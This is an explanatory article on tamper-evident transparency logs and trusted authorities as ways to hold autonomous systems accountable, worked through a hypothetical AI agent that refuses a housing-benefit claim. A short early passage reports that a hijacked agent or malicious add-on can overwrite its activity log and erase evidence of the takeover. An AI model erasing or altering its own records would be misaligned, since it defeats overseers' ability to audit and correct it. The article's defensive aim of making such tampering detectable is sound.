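# Transparency logs and trusted authorities as ways to hold autonomous systems accountable

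## Why automated decisions need a record that outsiders can check

An autonomous system is software or a machine that decides or acts without a person approving each step. When it gets something wrong, someone has to establish what it did and who is responsible. Two broad approaches make this possible. The first is a transparency log, a public list that its keeper can only add to, with cryptography that lets outsiders detect any change or deletion. The best-known logs list the certificates that identify websites. The second is a trusted authority, such as a regulator, accident investigator or certifier, which holds the record or approves the action. Everyone else has to assume that the authority is honest and competent because they cannot check.

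### The refused claim

Suppose a public agency runs an AI agent that grants, refuses and stops benefit payments by itself. The agent refuses a claim for housing support because, according to its letter, the household earns 1,940 a month and the limit is 1,800. The claimant replies that she earns 1,490 and that she sent payslips to prove it. She appeals, and the agency prints out the entry for her case, which lists an income of 1,940, a limit of 1,800 and a refusal.

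The agency keeps that entry in a file on its own server, where a dozen staff, the software supplier and possibly the agent itself can edit it. The printout looks the same whether the entry is accurate and the claimant misread her payslips, the agent swapped two digits, or someone altered the file after the appeal arrived.

The agent is hypothetical, but governments are moving towards using ones like it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) lists benefits claims among the work that AI agents are taking on in government. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses cases in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and flags potential problems. Flagging a case stops short of refusing it, but payment errors can affect a state's budget. Most states with a payment error rate of at least 6 percent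 will eventually have to pay a share of the benefits, up to 15 percent, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent. An agency in that position has a stake in what its own files show about errors, which is a good reason for someone outside the agency to keep those records too.

Attackers, as well as the agency, could tamper with the record. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their activity to a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an attacker who takes over an agent can consequently erase the evidence of the takeover. A cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems.

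European law only partly fills the gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of that article of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell people that they are subject to the system. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The article gives claimants no way to check that the logs are unaltered, and the logs could be deleted before a slow appeal ends.

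An operator with privileged access to information such as logs of known errors can manipulate what it discloses. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a review of log-based transparency, points to Horizon, the British Post Office accounting system linked to one of the country's biggest miscarriages of justice. Hicks adds that people often assume a program ran correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and that systems often fail to produce that evidence. Someone who claims there was an error therefore has to prove it using records that only the operator holds.

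### Five questions for the appeal

To check a decision, an outsider needs to know what the agent decided and whether that was its only decision on the case. They also need to know which inputs it used, including whether it worked from the payslips as the claimant sent them or from a figure that another program had read off them. Finally, they need to know which version of the agent was running, under whose authority it ran, who set the limit at 1,800, and whether the record is complete.

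An agency may be unable to answer even if it wants to. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that organisations often cannot reconstruct which version of a model was live, which data influenced it or who approved its release. In their hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs the model version, the prompt templates and settings active at the time, the approvals behind them and any emergency fixes. In many real deployments, that information is scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads. The benefits agency would have the same trouble, since an agent's version includes its written instructions as well as the underlying model. An edit to those instructions can turn a grant into a refusal even if the model stays the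 same.

Completeness is the hardest of the five because nothing in the file shows that an act or decision is missing. Suppose the agent first granted the claim, and a second run an hour later refused it. A file that held only the second run would look in order. The claimant could expose the gap only with something from outside the file, such as a letter or a bank transfer that matches no entry.

### What it means to answer for a decision

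In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday political usage, in which accountability can mean little more than good conduct. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely providing information. The consequences don't have to be formal sanctions, which many ombudsmen have no power to impose even though they still get people redress.

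Computer scientists have worried more about naming the right culprit. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) requires an accountable protocol, which is a set of rules for exchanging messages, to always identify the parties who caused a violation. A party or group counts as a cause if it broke the rules, its misbehaviour would have been enough to cause the violation even if everyone else had behaved, and no smaller group within it meets the same test. If two people collude to leak a secret that neither could leak alone, the protocol must name them as a pair.

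A small hospital example shows how outsiders can check such a record. Because emergencies happen, doctors can open any patient's file, but only with a digitally signed request, and a central gatekeeper logs every request. An attacker controls doctors 1, 2 and 3. Doctors 1 and 2 sign requests that the rules forbid, and doctor 3 signs nothing. The correct verdict is that doctors 1 and 2 are separate causes and doctor 3 is not a cause. A simple program can reach this verdict from the log alone. Anyone with a copy of the log can therefore repeat the judgement, so the public can take the place of a trusted judge. However, the example assumes that the gatekeeper is honest. If the gatekeeper dropped a request from the log, the verdict would be wrong and nobody could tell.

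In a variation of this case, doctor 1 gets a forbidden request through with the approval of a corrupt chief of medicine. Most people would blame both. But doctor 1 could have made the same request alone, by the ordinary route, so under a definition based only on what each party could have done, all the blame falls on doctor 1. Künnemann and colleagues avoid this by comparing only courses of events that resemble what really happened. The benefits agency therefore needs to record more than outcomes. If a caseworker and a supplier changed the income limit together, the record has to show how the change went through.

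Accountability is the ability to establish that someone broke a rule, name everyone responsible and no one else, and make consequences possible. Responsibility lies with people and organisations. Kroll, in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, insists that a system's creators, operators and controllers must answer for its outcomes. Xu (2026), in *Distributed Security*, explains that cryptography contributes evidence that ties misbehaviour to a specific party.

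Transparency requires less than accountability. It makes information visible but does not oblige anyone to look at it or answer for it. If the agency published every refusal in a spreadsheet, it would be transparent, but the claimant might still have nobody to complain to. Research that Hicks reviews found something similar in England, where accountability weakened after the government replaced formal audits of local authorities with a duty to publish datasets. The same research found that publication can help in countries where the official auditors are corrupt.

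Explainability means that the reasons for a decision are intelligible. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) distinguishes three terms: transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. The claimant's letter is intelligible, because anyone can follow "1,940 is more than 1,800". But the explanation may still be false, and she can't tell whether it is without a record of the inputs that nobody has altered since it was made.

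### Hashes, signatures and public keys

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes. With the widely used function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash. So if the claimant had received the hash of her case entry on the night of the refusal, she could hash the agency's printout herself and see whether the entry had changed since then. If only the agency had kept the hash, it could have edited the entry and replaced the hash with a new one that matched.

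A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The method known as RSA works even with tiny numbers. Say the agency publishes the pair (33, 3) as its public key and keeps the number 7 secret. It wants to sign an entry whose hash is 4. It raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

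$$4^7 = 16384, \qquad 16384 \bmod 33 = 16$$

The signature is 16. The claimant, who knows only 33 and 3, reverses the step:

$$16^3 = 4096, \qquad 4096 \bmod 33 = 4$$

She gets back 4, which matches the hash of her entry. If someone had altered the entry so that its hash was 5, the two numbers would not match. With a key this small, anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the secret 7. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long to prevent that.

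A public key is only useful to someone who knows whose it is. The claimant might receive two letters, one with a signature that is valid under the key (33, 3) and one with a signature that is valid under (55, 3). If the agency has registered only (33, 3) in its name, the second letter could have come from anybody.

Another limit is that a signature ties the agency to a statement without showing the claimant whether it is the only one the agency signed. The agency could sign two different entries for the same case and produce whichever suited it at the time, and either would pass the check.

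### Publish the record, or hand it over

A transparency log deals with this by keeping the record where the agency cannot revise it unnoticed. The agency sends each decision, or just its hash, to the log soon after the agent acts. The log operator adds the entry and regularly signs a short summary of the entire list, called a tree head. Short proofs let outsiders check that an entry is in the list and that the list has only grown. If someone later changes the claimant's income figure, the new version will not match what others have already seen. Hicks writes that, if the cryptography is sound, the remaining threat to the logging itself is an operator that interferes with what reaches the log. The log also preserves any mistake in the original entry, such as an income of 1,490 that the agent misread as 1,940.

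With a trusted authority, the agency hands the record or part of the decision to a body that people already rely on. A benefits inspectorate might receive a sealed copy of every case, much as an accident investigator takes charge of an aircraft's data recorder. Or a certifier might have to approve each version of the agent before it goes live. Unlike a log, such a body can read payslips that nobody would want on a public list, question the supplier and decide whether the refusal was lawful. But the claimant has to take its word. Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, argue that notaries and authorities need to be accountable themselves, since the prospect of exposure gives them a strong incentive to follow the rules. Capacity is also a problem. Hicks notes that the British body that audits police requests for telecommunications data does so by inspecting a limited number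 of offices.

Both designs divide the work among several parties. In the benefits case the roles could fall out like this:

| Role | Task | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the autonomous system and answers for it | The agency |
| Log operator | Keeps the transparency log | The national archive, or the agency itself |
| Monitor | Reads the entries and looks for wrong ones | A welfare charity that notices a jump in refusals |
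| Witness | Countersigns a tree head after checking that it extends the last one it signed | A university |
| Relying party | Acts on a record or decision, and can reject it if it is not in the log | The bank that makes the agency's payments |
| Trusted authority | Holds the record or approves the action, with no outside check | The benefits inspectorate |

The bank can reject a payment order that has no log entry, which gives the agency a reason to log its grants. But a refusal involves no payment, so the bank never learns of it and can't require a log entry. Someone else would have to require one, such as an appeals tribunal that treated every unlogged refusal as void.

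### What recent proposals ask for

Proposals for governing AI agents have begun to include records of this sort. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about markets in which AI agents deal with one another, proposes recording agents' transactions and decisions in an append-only ledger. Each entry would be hashed and chained to the others, so changing an old entry would break the links after it. Overseers could then trace a harmful outcome back through many agents to the decision that started it. The paper also proposes a directory that ties every agent's public key to the verified legal identity of its owner, which would settle the claimant's puzzle about the two letters.

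A scientific meeting on AI safety that Singapore organised in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them is auditability, which includes tamper-evident logs. But it provides for "authorised parties", not the general public, to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions. Under the accompanying guidance, developers should also let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. In the benefits case, however, the user is the agency, and the claimant is the person the agent acts on. Unless someone authorises her or gives her an early hash of her entry, she has to rely on an inspector's assurance that the file is intact.

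## How an append-only log proves that nothing was changed

Transparency logs grew out of the narrower problem of showing that a digital document existed on a certain date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) takes the laboratory notebook as its model. An inventor fills the notebook's numbered, sewn-in pages in order, so it is hard to backdate an entry without leaving marks. A digital file can be changed without leaving such marks. Haber and Stornetta wanted the data alone to provide the same protection as the notebook, even if the service that issued the dates was dishonest.

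### Linked time-stamps

The simplest approach is to deposit a copy of every document with a time-stamping service, which records when each one arrived. But the service can then read the documents, long ones take a lot of bandwidth and storage, and it may lose or corrupt its copies. Sending only a hash solves the privacy and size problems. If the service adds the date to the hash, signs the result and sends it back, it doesn't need to store anything. But it could still collude with someone and sign a false date.

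Haber and Stornetta's timestamping scheme links each certificate to the ones before and after it. When a request arrives, the service signs a certificate containing the request's number, the time, the client's identity and the document's hash. The certificate also includes the time, client and hash from the previous request, plus a hash of that request's own link to the one before it. When the next request arrives, the service tells the earlier client who made it. Anyone who doubts the document's date can then ask that next client for their certificate, which should contain the disputed hash, and can keep checking with later clients for as long as they like.

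If the benefits agency time-stamps its refusal on 3 March, it can't get a 3 March time-stamp in May for a version with a different income, even with the service's help. Other clients already hold the certificates that followed on 3 March, and the first of those contains the hash of the original. The agency can't post-date a document either, because the certificate would need hashes from requests that nobody has made yet. The remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a whole chain of time-stamps, long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

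Publishing a hash from the chain in a newspaper makes the chain much harder to forge, because a forger would have to change everybody's copy of the newspaper. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber with the chain's current hash in the *New York Times*.

Haber and Stornetta also suggested time-stamping ordinary business records. A company could add the hash of each day's documents to a daily log and time-stamp just the log. Nobody knows that day which documents will later prove incriminating, and by the time they find out, it is too late to change them without detection. The agency is in the same position on the night of the refusal, when it can't know which claimants will appeal.

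### Hash chains

Without the clients and dates, what remains is a hash chain. Suppose the agent makes eight decisions in one night, $d_1$ to $d_8$, and the sixth is the refused housing claim. Writing $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining two pieces of data end to end, the chain is

$$c_1 = H(d_1), \qquad c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, d_i)$$

Each value depends on every decision up to that point. If someone edits or deletes $d_6$, swaps it with $d_7$, or inserts something before it, then $c_6$, $c_7$ and $c_8$ all change.

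However, the agency can recompute those three values in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be as valid as the old one. Only someone who kept one of the old values can detect the edit. Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the agency drops $d_7$ and $d_8$, it doesn't have to recompute anything, because the chain from $d_1$ to $d_6$ was already valid before they were added. Only someone who holds $c_7$ or $c_8$ can tell that something is missing. So the agency has to publish the latest chain value often, since it can still rewrite anything it added after the last publication.

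Checking a chain is also slow. To confirm that $d_6$ belongs to a chain that ends in $c_{1000}$, the claimant needs $c_5$ and all 994 decisions after hers, or just their hashes if the chain links hashes of the entries. Tomašev and colleagues propose a ledger of this kind for markets of AI agents, but few people would bother to check it if it held millions of transactions.

### From a chain to a tree

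*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) shortens checking by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. A newspaper needs to print only that final hash. Each participant keeps a short list of the hashes that were combined with theirs at each level, and can use it to show that their document was included. With $N$ documents, checking takes about $\log_2 N$ steps instead of up to $N$. Ralph Merkle had earlier used this structure, now called a Merkle tree, to authenticate a directory of public keys. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta still recommended a chain when the exact order of entries matters. Later designs preserve the order by filling one growing tree from left to right.

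The best-known rules for such a tree come from *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), a specification for public logs of website certificates. A newer specification has replaced it, but the 2013 hashing rules are still in use. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to building other kinds of logs, uses the same leaf hash by default.

At the bottom of the tree is a leaf hash for every entry. Above that, each node is the hash of the two nodes below it:

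$$\text{leaf} = \text{SHA-256}(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, \text{entry})$$

$$\text{node} = \text{SHA-256}(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

The codes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes, with the values zero and one, that distinguish entries from nodes. Without them, a dishonest log operator could join two leaf hashes into a 64-byte string and pass it off as a logged entry, because the string's hash would equal the node above those leaves.

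For the eight decisions, the tree looks like this. The digits in each name show which decisions the hash covers.

```
                       root8
                 /               \
            h1234                 h5678
           /     \               /     \
        h12       h34         h56       h78
       /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
      h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
      |    |    |    |      |    |    |    |
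      d1   d2   d3   d4     d5   d6   d7   d8
```

The log operator then signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries, the time and the hash at the top of the tree, known as the root. A busy log adds entries in batches, so there may be a wait before the next tree head. In the meantime, the operator can issue an inclusion promise, a signed commitment to add the entry within a set time. Someone must later check that the operator kept the promise.

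### Proving that the refusal is in the log

Suppose the claimant has a copy of her decision, $d_6$, and a signed tree head for the log of eight. To show that the decision is included, the log operator sends her three hashes: $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. She works her way up the tree:

$$h_6 = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, d_6)$$

$$h_{56} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_5 \,\|\, h_6)$$

$$h_{5678} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78})$$

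$$\text{root}_8 = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678})$$

If the result equals the root in the tree head, her decision is the sixth entry. She never sees the other seven decisions. It doesn't matter who sends her the three hashes or whether they are signed, since wrong ones would give a different root.

In practice, the claimant's phone or a charity's website would do the arithmetic. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a working service that lets people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. Each proof from the service is a few lines of text containing the entry's position, the hashes and the signed tree head. The user's program has the log's public key built in, so it can check the proof without contacting the log again. Valsorda compares such a proof to a "fat signature" because a program can use it wherever it would otherwise check a digital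 signature.

### Proving that the log only grew

Now suppose a welfare charity saved the tree head after the sixth decision, and the log has since grown to eight. In a tree of six, the first four entries go on the left and the other two on the right:

$$\text{root}_6 = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{56})$$

For a consistency proof, the log operator sends $h_{56}$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. The charity first combines $h_{1234}$ and $h_{56}$, and checks that the result is the root it saved. It then uses the same two hashes, together with $h_{78}$, to compute the root of the log of eight:

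$$\text{root}_8 = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78}))$$

If this matches the new tree head, both logs have the same first six decisions in the same order. The charity can replace its old tree head with the new one and repeat the check next time.

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives a procedure for doing this in ordinary software. A program stores only the size and root of the latest version of the log it has accepted. When it needs an entry beyond that point, it fetches the newest tree head, requests a consistency proof, and stops if the proof fails. If the proof succeeds, it checks that the log includes the entry.

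### Altering the income figure

Suppose the original entry for the housing claim recorded a refusal and an income of 1,490, which is below the limit of 1,800 and so doesn't justify refusal. When the appeal arrives, someone at the agency, which runs the log itself, changes the income to 1,940 to make the refusal look correct. The edit changes $h_6$, and with it $h_{56}$, $h_{5678}$ and the root.

If the agency leaves the signed tree head unchanged, the inclusion check fails. The claimant hashes the altered printout, combines it with $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$, and gets a root that doesn't match the signed one. The agency can't fix this by sending her three different hashes, because it would have to break the hash function to find ones that lead from the altered entry to the old root.

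The agency could instead sign a new tree head for the altered log. The inclusion check would then pass, and someone who had never seen an earlier tree head would have no reason to object. But the charity still has the tree head for six decisions and asks for a consistency proof. The proof must supply a single value of $h_{56}$ that produces both roots. The check fails because the old root requires the original value and the new root requires the altered one. Anyone who kept the old tree head for all eight decisions doesn't need a proof, because they have two tree heads signed by the agency that give different roots for the same number of entries. The agency can't blame the conflict on someone else unless it says that someone stole its key.

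The other seven claimants wouldn't notice the alteration if they checked only their own entries against the new tree head, because those entries are all in the altered log. An inclusion proof under the newest tree head therefore can't replace a consistency check against an older one.

### How long the proofs are

An inclusion proof for a log of $n$ entries takes at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each hash is 32 bytes long. For 10,000 decisions, that makes 14 hashes or 448 bytes. For a billion,

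$$\lceil \log_2 10^9 \rceil = 30, \qquad 30 \times 32 = 960 \text{ bytes}$$

A consistency proof can take one more hash, for a total of 992 bytes. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the maximum length of either kind of proof. With a hash chain of a billion entries, by contrast, a proof for a randomly chosen entry would need about 500 million hashes, or 16 gigabytes.

Real systems sometimes send more data than a proof needs. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* recommends that logs serve the tree in fixed blocks, called tiles, which programs can store and reuse. A typical proof from a log of 100 million records then takes about 24 kilobytes, but many proofs share the same tiles.

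Crosby and Wallach built and measured a log of this type, which they called a history tree, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). The tree in the certificate specification is essentially the same, except in how it handles sizes that aren't powers of two. They collected four million events from thirteen servers in their department over 106 hours and replayed them twenty times to get 80 million. A proof for a random event was about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their proofs were longer than the minimum partly because every node carried labels for searching as well as a hash.

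The prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core and spent over 80 percent of that time on signatures. It would have added 10,500 a second if the signatures had been computed elsewhere. Even at the slower rate, an agency that made 10,000 decisions a day could log each day's decisions in about six seconds. The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events that were still in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the whole log, because it had to fetch data from disk. The tree roughly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to 14 gigabytes of events.

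Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody checks it. A log operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular tree head can roll the log back to an earlier point and add different entries from there. They therefore want whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting tree head to independent auditors at once, so that the submitter cannot later collude with the operator to change the entry. In the benefits case, the agency submits the entries and may also run the log, so a tree head that only the agency holds gives no protection against tampering.

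### Finding every decision about one person

The claimant may also want to know whether the agent granted her claim before refusing it. An inclusion proof can't show this, because the tree is ordered by time and an earlier decision on her case could be anywhere in it. To rule one out, she would have to read every entry. Valsorda's keyserver has the same limitation: to show a user every key listed for their email address, the program has to go through the entire log.

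Crosby and Wallach partly solve this by attaching labels to the tree. Suppose $d_2$ and $d_6$ are refusals and the other six decisions are grants. Each leaf carries the label "refusal" or "no refusal", and a node gets the label "refusal" if either node directly below it has that label. The labels go into the hashes, so nobody can change them unnoticed. To prove that there are only two refusals, the log operator sends the path down to each of them. It doesn't need to open $h_{34}$ or $h_{78}$, since their labels show no refusals underneath.

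This works well for a few categories that the log's designers choose in advance, but less well for hundreds of thousands of claimants, because nodes near the root would need either a label for everyone below them or an approximate summary that produces false matches. It also depends on the submitter labelling the entry correctly.

A verifiable map is a tree in which an entry's position depends on a key, such as a case number, instead of when it was added. In *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015), the position is the SHA-256 hash of the key, so the tree has a leaf for each of the $2^{256}$ possible hashes. Almost all the leaves are empty, and empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so the software can compute that hash once and reuse it without storing the whole tree. The claimant hashes her case number, goes to that leaf and finds the list of decisions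 about her, with a short proof that it belongs under the map's root. If the leaf is empty, the same kind of proof shows that the map has nothing on her case.

But a map makes changes over time harder to check. The agency could remove the earlier grant from the claimant's leaf on Monday, when she looks, and put it back on Tuesday. transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps* explains that she can't rule this out efficiently, because confirming that a new version only adds to an old one requires comparing their full contents or checking a separate proof for every addition. For the same reason, the article rejects a claim in the 2015 paper that users of a map can efficiently detect when its operator shows different versions to different people. An updated version of the paper, also called *Verifiable Data Structures*, says that this is hard for maps that change.

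Hicks describes the same trade-off. A tree ordered by time makes it efficient to prove that nothing changed but inefficient to look things up, while a tree ordered by key does the opposite. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju, Papadopoulos and colleagues designed a structure in which both kinds of proof are short, but adding entries is slow and the structure uses so much memory that they don't yet consider it practical.

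The usual compromise is a log-backed map, in which the log remains the official record and a fixed rule turns its entries into a map. Anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the map from the log and check its root against the operator's. The operator also publishes every root of the map in a log, so auditors can check the same versions that users see. The claimant gets her short list, but she relies on at least one auditor having rebuilt the map.

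| Structure | Prove that one decision is present | Prove that nothing earlier changed | Find every decision on one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Go through all later entries | Go through all entries added since | Read everything |
| Log as a Merkle tree | About $\log_2 n$ hashes | About $\log_2 n$ hashes | Read everything |
| Verifiable map | Short proof | Compare the full contents | Short proof |
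| Log-backed map | Short proof | Short proof for the log, but auditors must rebuild the map | Short proof |

Rebuilding takes time, which limits how often the map can change. Google's TrustFabric team has built maps with about a billion ($2^{30}$) entries and updated them roughly every half hour, according to transparency.dev. That would be fast enough for appeals against benefit decisions. An experimental version, described in transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index*, stores only the positions of the relevant log entries, like the index at the back of a book. Users of messaging services have a related need to check which encryption keys a service has given out in their name. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2025), a draft internet standard, includes an efficient search for the entries that concern one user.

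### Using a public blockchain instead

A public blockchain such as Bitcoin uses the same parts. Its blocks form a hash chain, and a Merkle tree in each block covers that block's transactions. The original Bitcoin paper cites the work on time-stamping, as Decentralized Thoughts points out.

A transparency log has one operator, which can add whatever it likes and try to change old entries. In Bitcoin, by contrast, thousands of computers follow a shared procedure, called a consensus protocol, to agree on the next block. They compete to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computation, and everyone accepts the valid chain with the most computation behind it. To change an old entry, an attacker would have to redo the computation for its block and every later one faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks. Consensus therefore makes the record hard to rewrite, whereas a transparency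 log only makes rewriting detectable. Consensus also makes it hard to keep two groups of readers on different versions.

Checking the chain duplicates a lot of work, because every computer that checks it fully has to process every entry. Whoever submits an entry usually pays a fee and waits for a block, which takes about ten minutes on average in Bitcoin. Hicks notes that centralised systems are typically more efficient and easier to run, and suggests adding a decentralised layer of transparency on top of a centralised system.

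The agency could do this by keeping an ordinary log and putting only its root hash on the blockchain, say once an hour. One 32-byte hash would cover any number of decisions. Aspegren's master's thesis presents b_verify, a protocol that uses Bitcoin in a similar way for many separate logs. Showing two people conflicting versions of a log then becomes as hard as spending the same bitcoin twice. For the benefits agency, a daily notice in a newspaper might work nearly as well.

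### What a valid proof guarantees

All of these proofs depend on the hash function. SHA-1, a reasonable choice in 1995, was unsafe by 2017, when researchers produced two different files with the same hash. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* predicts that SHA-256 will eventually fail too. Haber and Stornetta point out that a broken hash function is worse for records than for payments, because it casts doubt on every old time-stamp but leaves completed payments valid. The remedy is to time-stamp the old records again with a better function before the old one fails. Bayer and colleagues corrected a mistake in the original version of this idea, which renewed only the certificate. The new time-stamp has to cover the document as well, because otherwise someone who can find two documents with the same hash could swap one for the other.

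The proofs also cover only the data that went into the hashes. Google suggests keeping large or sensitive files elsewhere and logging just their hashes. If the agency did that with the payslips and later lost them, the log would still contain their hashes intact, but nobody could recover the payslips from them.

Suppose those conditions hold, the charity has a tree head for the first $m$ entries, and a later tree head passes the consistency check. Then the first $m$ entries are the same under both tree heads, and nobody can produce valid inclusion proofs for two different versions of any of them. This guarantee does not cover changes that the agency made before the charity obtained its first tree head.

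transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the log operator from the check that the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do some of the checks and believe they have done them all. If the agent misread the payslip and logged 1,940 from the start, every proof in the housing case would be valid. They would also be valid if the earlier grant had never reached the log. And the claimant can't tell from her own proofs whether the agency gave the charity the same tree head that it gave her.

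## How outsiders make sure everyone sees the same log

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log represented by one tree head, and a consistency proof shows that the log behind a newer tree head extends the log behind an older one. The claimant can't learn from either proof what the log operator has shown to other people. A dishonest operator can therefore keep two logs, run each correctly, and show them to different people.

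### A split view of the refused claim

Suppose the agency runs the log itself, and an appeals tribunal treats every unlogged refusal as void. The agency therefore needs the refusal to appear in the log the claimant sees. But the national audit office also reads the log to count refusals, and the agency wants that count to stay low. So it builds two trees. The sixth entry is the claimant's refusal, $d_6$, in her tree and an invented grant, $x$, in the audit office's tree. The other seven entries are the same.

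$$\text{root}_{\text{claimant}} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_5 \,\|\, h_6) \,\|\, h_{78}))$$

$$\text{root}_{\text{audit}} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_5 \,\|\, h_x) \,\|\, h_{78}))$$

The agency signs a tree head for each version of the log. The claimant receives $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$, and her inclusion check produces the first root. The audit office downloads all eight entries in its version, rebuilds the tree and gets the second root. The next night the agency adds the new decisions to both trees, so both parties can also confirm that their log has only grown. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) points out that this attack always works if people communicate only with the log's server, because the server can perform every operation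 on each version honestly.

This is a split view, and the agency can never undo it. A tree with $x$ in sixth place can't extend a tree with $d_6$ there, so no valid consistency proof connects the two versions. For as long as the log runs, the agency has to keep track of who sees which version. If the claimant and the audit office ever compare tree heads, the agency's signatures on two conflicting roots will expose the split.

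### A promise that the log operator never keeps

A log operator can also hide an entry from everybody at once. If the refusal letter carries an inclusion promise but the operator never adds the entry, everyone still sees the same log, so comparing tree heads doesn't reveal the omission. The audit office can read every entry without noticing, because it doesn't know that the promise exists. The claimant, who holds the promise, can ask for an inclusion proof once the deadline has passed. If none arrives, the promise and a full copy of the log from after the deadline together show that the operator broke the promise.

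Web browsers are in the same position as the claimant. Before a browser accepts a website's certificate, it checks that certificate logs have promised to add it, typically within 24 hours. But *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) found no major browser that itself checks whether the log then added the certificate. A browser that queried the log about every certificate would reveal its user's browsing history to the log.

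Promises let a certificate authority, the company that vouches for a website's public key, issue a certificate without waiting for the log to update, according to *SoK: SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022). A benefits letter can wait an hour, so the agency could avoid promises by sending a receipt, meaning a signed tree head with an inclusion proof. The split view would still be possible, because a receipt shows only that the refusal is in one version of the log.

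### Passing tree heads around

The most direct way to expose a split view is gossip, in which people exchange the tree heads they have received. The claimant could send hers to the welfare charity, which could forward it to the audit office. In Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues' implementation, a tree head is 112 bytes. The tree head contains nothing about her case, so the recipients learn only which version of the log she saw and when the operator signed it.

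If two tree heads cover the same number of entries, the recipient compares their roots. If the sizes differ, the recipient needs a consistency proof, which the agency might refuse to supply. A monitor with a full copy of the log doesn't need a proof from the agency. For example, if the claimant's tree head covers eight entries, the monitor computes the root of the first eight entries in its own copy and checks whether it matches the claimant's root. *Transparency Overlays and Applications* (Chase and Meiklejohn, 2016) turns this comparison into evidence that a third party can verify, consisting of two signed tree heads and a proof that they conflict.

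*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) describes three ways for browsers to share what they have seen of a log. They can send the promises they have seen back through websites, use websites as pools where visitors leave and collect tree heads, or report directly to an auditor they trust.

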